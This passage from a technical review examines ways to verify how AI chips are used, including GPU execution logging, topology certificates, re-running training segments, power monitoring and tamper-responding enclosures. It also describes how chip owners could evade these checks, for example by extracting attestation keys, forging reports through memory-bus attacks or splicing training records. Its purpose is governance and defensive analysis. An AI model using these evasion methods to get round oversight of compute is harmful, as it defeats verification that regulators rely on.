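Logging every GPU thread separately would produce an enormous log. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, whose active members all execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard writes one record per warp. If threads in a warp take different branches, it writes one for each subgroup. At each kernel launch, WarpGuard also records a hash of the kernel, the thread layout and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch. The verifier compares these records with the permitted paths and launches.

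On a small NVIDIA computer for robots, WarpGuard detected a published attack that overwrites a kernel's return address. The prototype did not check the CPU log, however, and someone had to inspect the launch records by hand. It also slowed programs down considerably:

| Test programs | Slowdown, recording every block of code | Slowdown, recording functions only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel benchmarks (mean) | 39.3 times | 26.7 times |
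| Eight neural networks for images | 15.5–120 times | 1.9–6.9 times |

Even at the lowest overhead, a data centre would need nearly twice as many GPUs. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which may be fair for a robot with spare processing time. Most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert the recording code. Tracing hardware could avoid it, but none is publicly available on NVIDIA GPUs.

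The prototype's kernel hash is also weak. It uses FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that was not designed to resist deliberate collisions. The hash appears to cover only each instruction's position and operation code, so an attacker might change a constant without changing the hash. A cryptographic hash over the whole kernel would fix both problems.

WarpGuard's reports could easily be authenticated with a MAC, as APEX's are on a microcontroller. In a robot, where the verifier may be on the same device and serve the same owner, a shared key has few drawbacks. But WarpGuard's security depends on a trustworthy operating system and GPU driver. A data-centre operator who controls both could read the key or submit false logs, and using signatures instead would not prevent this. Even an accurate log might not reveal a change of model, since the same serving program can follow the same execution path with different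 weights.

### Topology certificates: recognising the chip

Someone who rents a cloud GPU may want to know whether it is the advertised model. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different parts of memory. The results form a map that depends on the chip's physical layout. On an H200, the multiprocessors split into two groups of 66, and access across the divide takes 31 extra cycles. An older V100 shows no such split.

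The map of one RTX 5090 barely changed in six hours at full load. A simple classifier also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for their claim that two chips of the same model can be told apart. They also used network delays to place a rented B200 within 44 km of its stated location.

A topology certificate combines hashes of the measurements, the measuring program and its settings. It uses no key, so the hashes show that nobody has changed the record since it was made, but not that the record was true. Alpay and Alpay argue that the topology map prevents a distant machine from answering for the rented GPU. But the map is not secret, so a dishonest host could record it once and supply the copy later.

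Adding a shared key would help only if the host could not read it, which requires the protected hardware that topology certificates are meant to do without. The method also does not verify firmware or workloads, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge for firmware. The method could help a verifier notice that an operator has substituted a different kind of chip.

### Re-running part of the work

A verifier can also check a declared job by repeating part of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier re-runs random segments between checkpoints on a computer that both sides trust and compares the results. For inference, it re-runs a sample of requests.

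The chip needs no secret key for this, but the operator must not be able to change the records after learning which ones the verifier will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches those hashes.

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, checking *k* random segments finds at least one with probability

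1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of segments are false, checking 60 random segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, this repeats only 0.6% of the work. But an operator could join records from two real training runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. Sixty checks would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

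#### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match an auditor's copy bit for bit.

For inference, the problem now looks manageable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results whenever the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests a GPU processes together) were the same. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary CPU. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, in which the order of additions varies from run to run.

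Exact matching can also expose hidden work, because secretly adding a request to a batch usually changes the rounding. However, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, so a careful operator might still be able to add a request undetected.

Training is harder to verify. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training systems, so a verifier may have to accept approximate matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

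#### Compared with a tag from the chip

Re-running avoids the shared key's main weakness. Another party with the same records can repeat the check, so a verifier can't simply invent a failure. But the records include model weights and users' data, so Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster in which the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves.

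Re-running the declared inference would not be enough to detect the training in the example, because that inference took place and the results would match. The verifier also has to account for the GPUs' remaining time. Power measurements and certificates that record GPU-hours can help with that.

### What the feasibility surveys conclude

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. He classes workload attestation in protected hardware, proof of training by replay and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, a total of five and a half to eight years.

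Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about putting the checks in AI chips. They expect that, without a major effort, such mechanisms will have unfixable flaws that let operators bypass them. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which can be simpler and could be added to existing machines by operators.

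Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for immature technology, so verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon. Ansari agrees that inspections are possible now, but points out that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart also think that one design for a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip could be ready for retrofitting in under two years. Ansari's timeline is longer partly because it includes the years needed for wide deployment.

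The surveys also differ on how feasible re-running is. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", while Baker and colleagues treat small trusted clusters as a research problem with plausible solutions. Both rely more on such clusters than on secrets in the operator's chips.

In earlier surveys, Scher and Thiergart expected power monitoring to be difficult against a state that was trying to hide its work, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured its false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since tested it on simulated data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full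 day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

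## When the chip's owner is the attacker

SMART and VRASED assume that the attacker reaches the device over a network and that the owner wants to detect the attack. An electricity company that finds malware on a meter, for example, will reset the meter. But when a regulator or a rival state checks an AI company's chips, the company may want them to pass even if they should fail. It also has the chips on its own premises for years, so it can buy laboratory equipment, practise on spare chips and wait for researchers to publish new attacks.

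Confidential computing comes closer to this situation because it already treats the operator's software as hostile. But as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, it still assumes that the cloud company won't physically attack the hardware. A cloud company could lose customers by breaking that trust, but an AI developer hiding a training run on its own chips has no such customers to lose.

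### Where the security argument breaks

VRASED's designers excluded physical attacks, so an owner who opens the chip does not contradict their theorem. The theorem just no longer applies.

An owner who reads the key K can compute the right tag for any challenge on an ordinary computer, just as the verifier can, so fresh challenges no longer help. VRASED's reduction also fails, because someone who has the key can produce valid tags without breaking HMAC.

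The later designs fail in the same way. RATA's modification time and APEX's EXEC flag are only inputs to the tag, so the owner can compute the tag over whatever values the verifier expects. A timing check on a chip's location also fails, because a server at the approved site can answer with the stolen key. Using signatures instead of a shared key would not help, because an owner who read the private key out of a GPU could use it to sign false reports.

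The owner could also alter the hardware without touching the key. VRASED's monitor can only reset the chip, so if the reset no longer takes effect, the monitor can satisfy all ten of its rules while malware keeps running. The tag would still be genuine, but it might not match what is in memory.

| Step in VRASED's argument | Owner has read the key | Owner has altered the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor obeys the ten rules | Still true | True of the published circuit, perhaps not of this chip |
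| The processor follows axioms A1 to A5 | Still true | Unsafe to assume |
| A completed run produces the right tag | Still true | No longer follows |
| The attacker does not know the key | False | Unsafe to assume |
| A valid answer shows what the chip's memory held | No longer follows | No longer follows |

### Secrets taken from AMD server processors

AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts virtual machines and signs reports about them. The H100's confidential computing relies on SEV-SNP, or on an equivalent from Intel or Arm, to protect the customer's software on the CPU. Each AMD processor derives its signing key from its firmware versions and a secret in its fuses.

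Asad and colleagues report that Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root secret from Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With that secret, an attacker can forge attestation reports for any firmware version on an affected chip.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) responds to a report from Shen about running unsigned start-up code. It describes a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that current server firmware prevents. The fix doesn't protect a secret that someone has already extracted, because new firmware cannot change the fuses and anyone with the secret can also derive the signing key for the repaired version. A verifier therefore can't tell from a report whether the owner extracted the secret while the chip ran older firmware.

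### Attacks through the memory

The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, let an attacker overwrite the memory of a protected virtual machine. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the attacker needed physical access, top software privileges on a machine with a non-compliant memory module, or control over the mechanism that approves start-up firmware updates. AMD rated the severity as medium and released a firmware fix. It also added a flag to the attestation report so a remote verifier can see that the new check has passed.

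The 2025 attacks needed physical access, and the vendors were less willing to address them. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which appears to concern the Battering RAM attack, AMD accepts that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines. AMD planned no mitigations because its threat model excludes such attacks. Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, also affected Intel's SGX on older servers. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

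In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the problem to newer Intel and AMD servers and did the most damage to attestation. In some cases, the researchers obtained "secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status", as quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements but passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Intel did not change its position, and AMD again ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

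With the stolen CPU keys, an attacker could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without the promised protection. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists "basic physical attacks", including taps on the memory bus, among the threats NVIDIA aims to stop. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect data in the host's memory, and they exclude those attacks from the threats they cover.

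AMD has made at least one exception, releasing mitigations for an attack it called out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, which needs physical access and could let someone run their own code on the processor that holds the keys.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a cloud service, but in compute governance it leaves out the most likely attacker, the chip's owner. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, the equipment for TEE.fail would cost about a thirtieth as much as one chip. The memory attacks would probably not reach a key that never leaves the chip package, as in VRASED, so a well-designed management processor should be harder to break. However, the Milan extraction shows that keeping a secret in the fuses is not enough by itself to protect it.

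### How much one leaked key costs

| Leaked key | Shared-key design | Public-key design | Which fares better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device's own key | False answers for one chip, to the verifier that shares the key | False reports for one chip, to anyone who has not heard that its certificate is revoked | About equal |
| One key in every chip of a product line | False answers for the whole line | False reports for the whole line | Public-key, because its chips have less reason to share |
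| The manufacturer's key for certifying chips | No such key exists | Valid certificates for any number of invented chips | Shared-key, unless its verifier's keys leak |

If each device has its own key, the damage from a stolen key depends on whether the verifier keeps a list of chips. A cloud customer usually cares only that a chip is genuine, so an attacker could use one stolen key to pass off many unprotected machines as genuine. A regulator that expects one answer from each of 10,000 listed GPUs would be unable to monitor only one GPU, which accounts for 720 of the 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month.

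But an owner who can extract the key from one chip can probably extract more. If each extraction took an hour, five people could work through all 10,000 in about a year. Separate keys make cheating slower and easier to notice, but they don't prevent it when extraction takes little work. And if one flaw affects a whole generation, as with Milan, a verifier has reason to doubt every chip in that generation, even though each has its own key.

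A key shared by a product line is far worse than one unique to each chip, because the owner needs to open only one chip, possibly a spare that was never under inspection. The verifier could not reject the forgeries without rejecting the honest chips too. Putting the same private key in every chip would be just as bad. Public-key designs make sharing a key easy to avoid, because each chip can have its own private key and anyone can still check its reports.

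As an intermediate option, AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with a key whose certificate does not identify the chip, which protects privacy. If such a key leaked, a verifier could not tell from the reports which machine was compromised.

The manufacturer's certifying key is not in the chip, so an owner would have to steal it from the manufacturer. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, and that key certifies the chips' own keys. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root's public key, so replacing the root would mean updating every verifier. In a shared-key design, the nearest equivalent to the manufacturer's certifying key is the verifier's own store of keys.

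A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen certifying key by keeping a list of the chips' public keys, recorded at the factory. The thief could still certify fake chips, but their keys would not be on the list, and the honest chips would remain usable.

### FlexHEG: a chip that erases its own keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in enclosures that respond to tampering. The proposal, known as FlexHEG, was written for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each enclosure would hold one or more AI chips, all their memory, and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the chips and the outside world, where it could see the data and instructions passing in and out, check claims about the chips' use, and sign the results.

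If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase all secrets from the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs claims. It could also permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit would be self-contained so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

An enclosure that erases the key when opened can restore the missing assumption in VRASED's argument. If erasure always finishes before the owner reaches the key, the owner can attack only through software. The enclosure would work equally well for a shared key, except that the verifier's copy would survive. It would presumably need its own power source, since an owner can unplug the card before opening it.

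A GPU whose key has been erased can no longer produce valid reports, but its owner can still train a model on it unless the enclosure also disables the chip. The verifier would have to treat missing reports as a warning and find out where the chip went.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish verifying what chips have done from guaranteeing what they will do. For verification, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could secretly open a large number of enclosures. For a guarantee, the enclosure has to disable the chips when someone tampers with it, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly won't care about leaving marks.

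An enclosure detects only physical intrusion, so it would not have detected the Milan extraction, which used software. The guarantee processor would still have to protect its key from the software around it, which is the problem VRASED addresses.

#### How mature it is

In 2025, FlexHEG was still a design with several technical problems to solve. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The enclosure has to let heat out, fit standard racks and rarely raise false alarms, without making the hardware much less reliable. If false alarms made one enclosure in a thousand wipe itself each year, a site with 10,000 would have ten unexplained failures a year, and an owner could hide a few real break-ins among them.

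Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace other chips in frontier AI development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding the parts to existing accelerators would be quicker, but an owner could more easily separate them from the chip.

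Manufacturers may not want to help. NVIDIA has said publicly that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argues that such controls would help hackers. FlexHEG's tamper response avoids part of this objection because nobody can trigger it remotely. But the proposal also suggests that chips could stop working unless they install an approved firmware update about every three months, which is much closer to what NVIDIA opposes.

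### Whether inspectors could do the job instead

On arrival, inspectors could choose a random sample of chips and check their seals, serial numbers and circuit boards. If an owner had opened 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, and each opened GPU showed visible damage, inspecting 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one opened GPU.

This works only if each chip has its own key. With one key for the whole product line, the owner needs to open only one chip, and the same 300 inspections would have a 3% chance of including it. If that chip was a spare kept elsewhere, the inspections would have no chance of including it.

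Even if each chip has its own key, inspectors can discover a theft only when they visit. If they visit every three months and find a broken seal, the verifier has to doubt that chip's reports since its last inspection, which was three months earlier, or longer ago if the previous visit's sample missed it. Inspectors could limit how long a stolen key is useful by installing new keys when they visit, if the chip allows it, but VRASED's key is in ROM and can't be changed. Software might also extract a key without leaving any mark for inspectors to find.

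Tamper-evident seals and random inspections look like a reasonable substitute for FlexHEG when the goal is to check past use, and governments could have them much sooner. But they can't restrain a state that expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. Only an enclosure that disables the chip is meant to handle that case.
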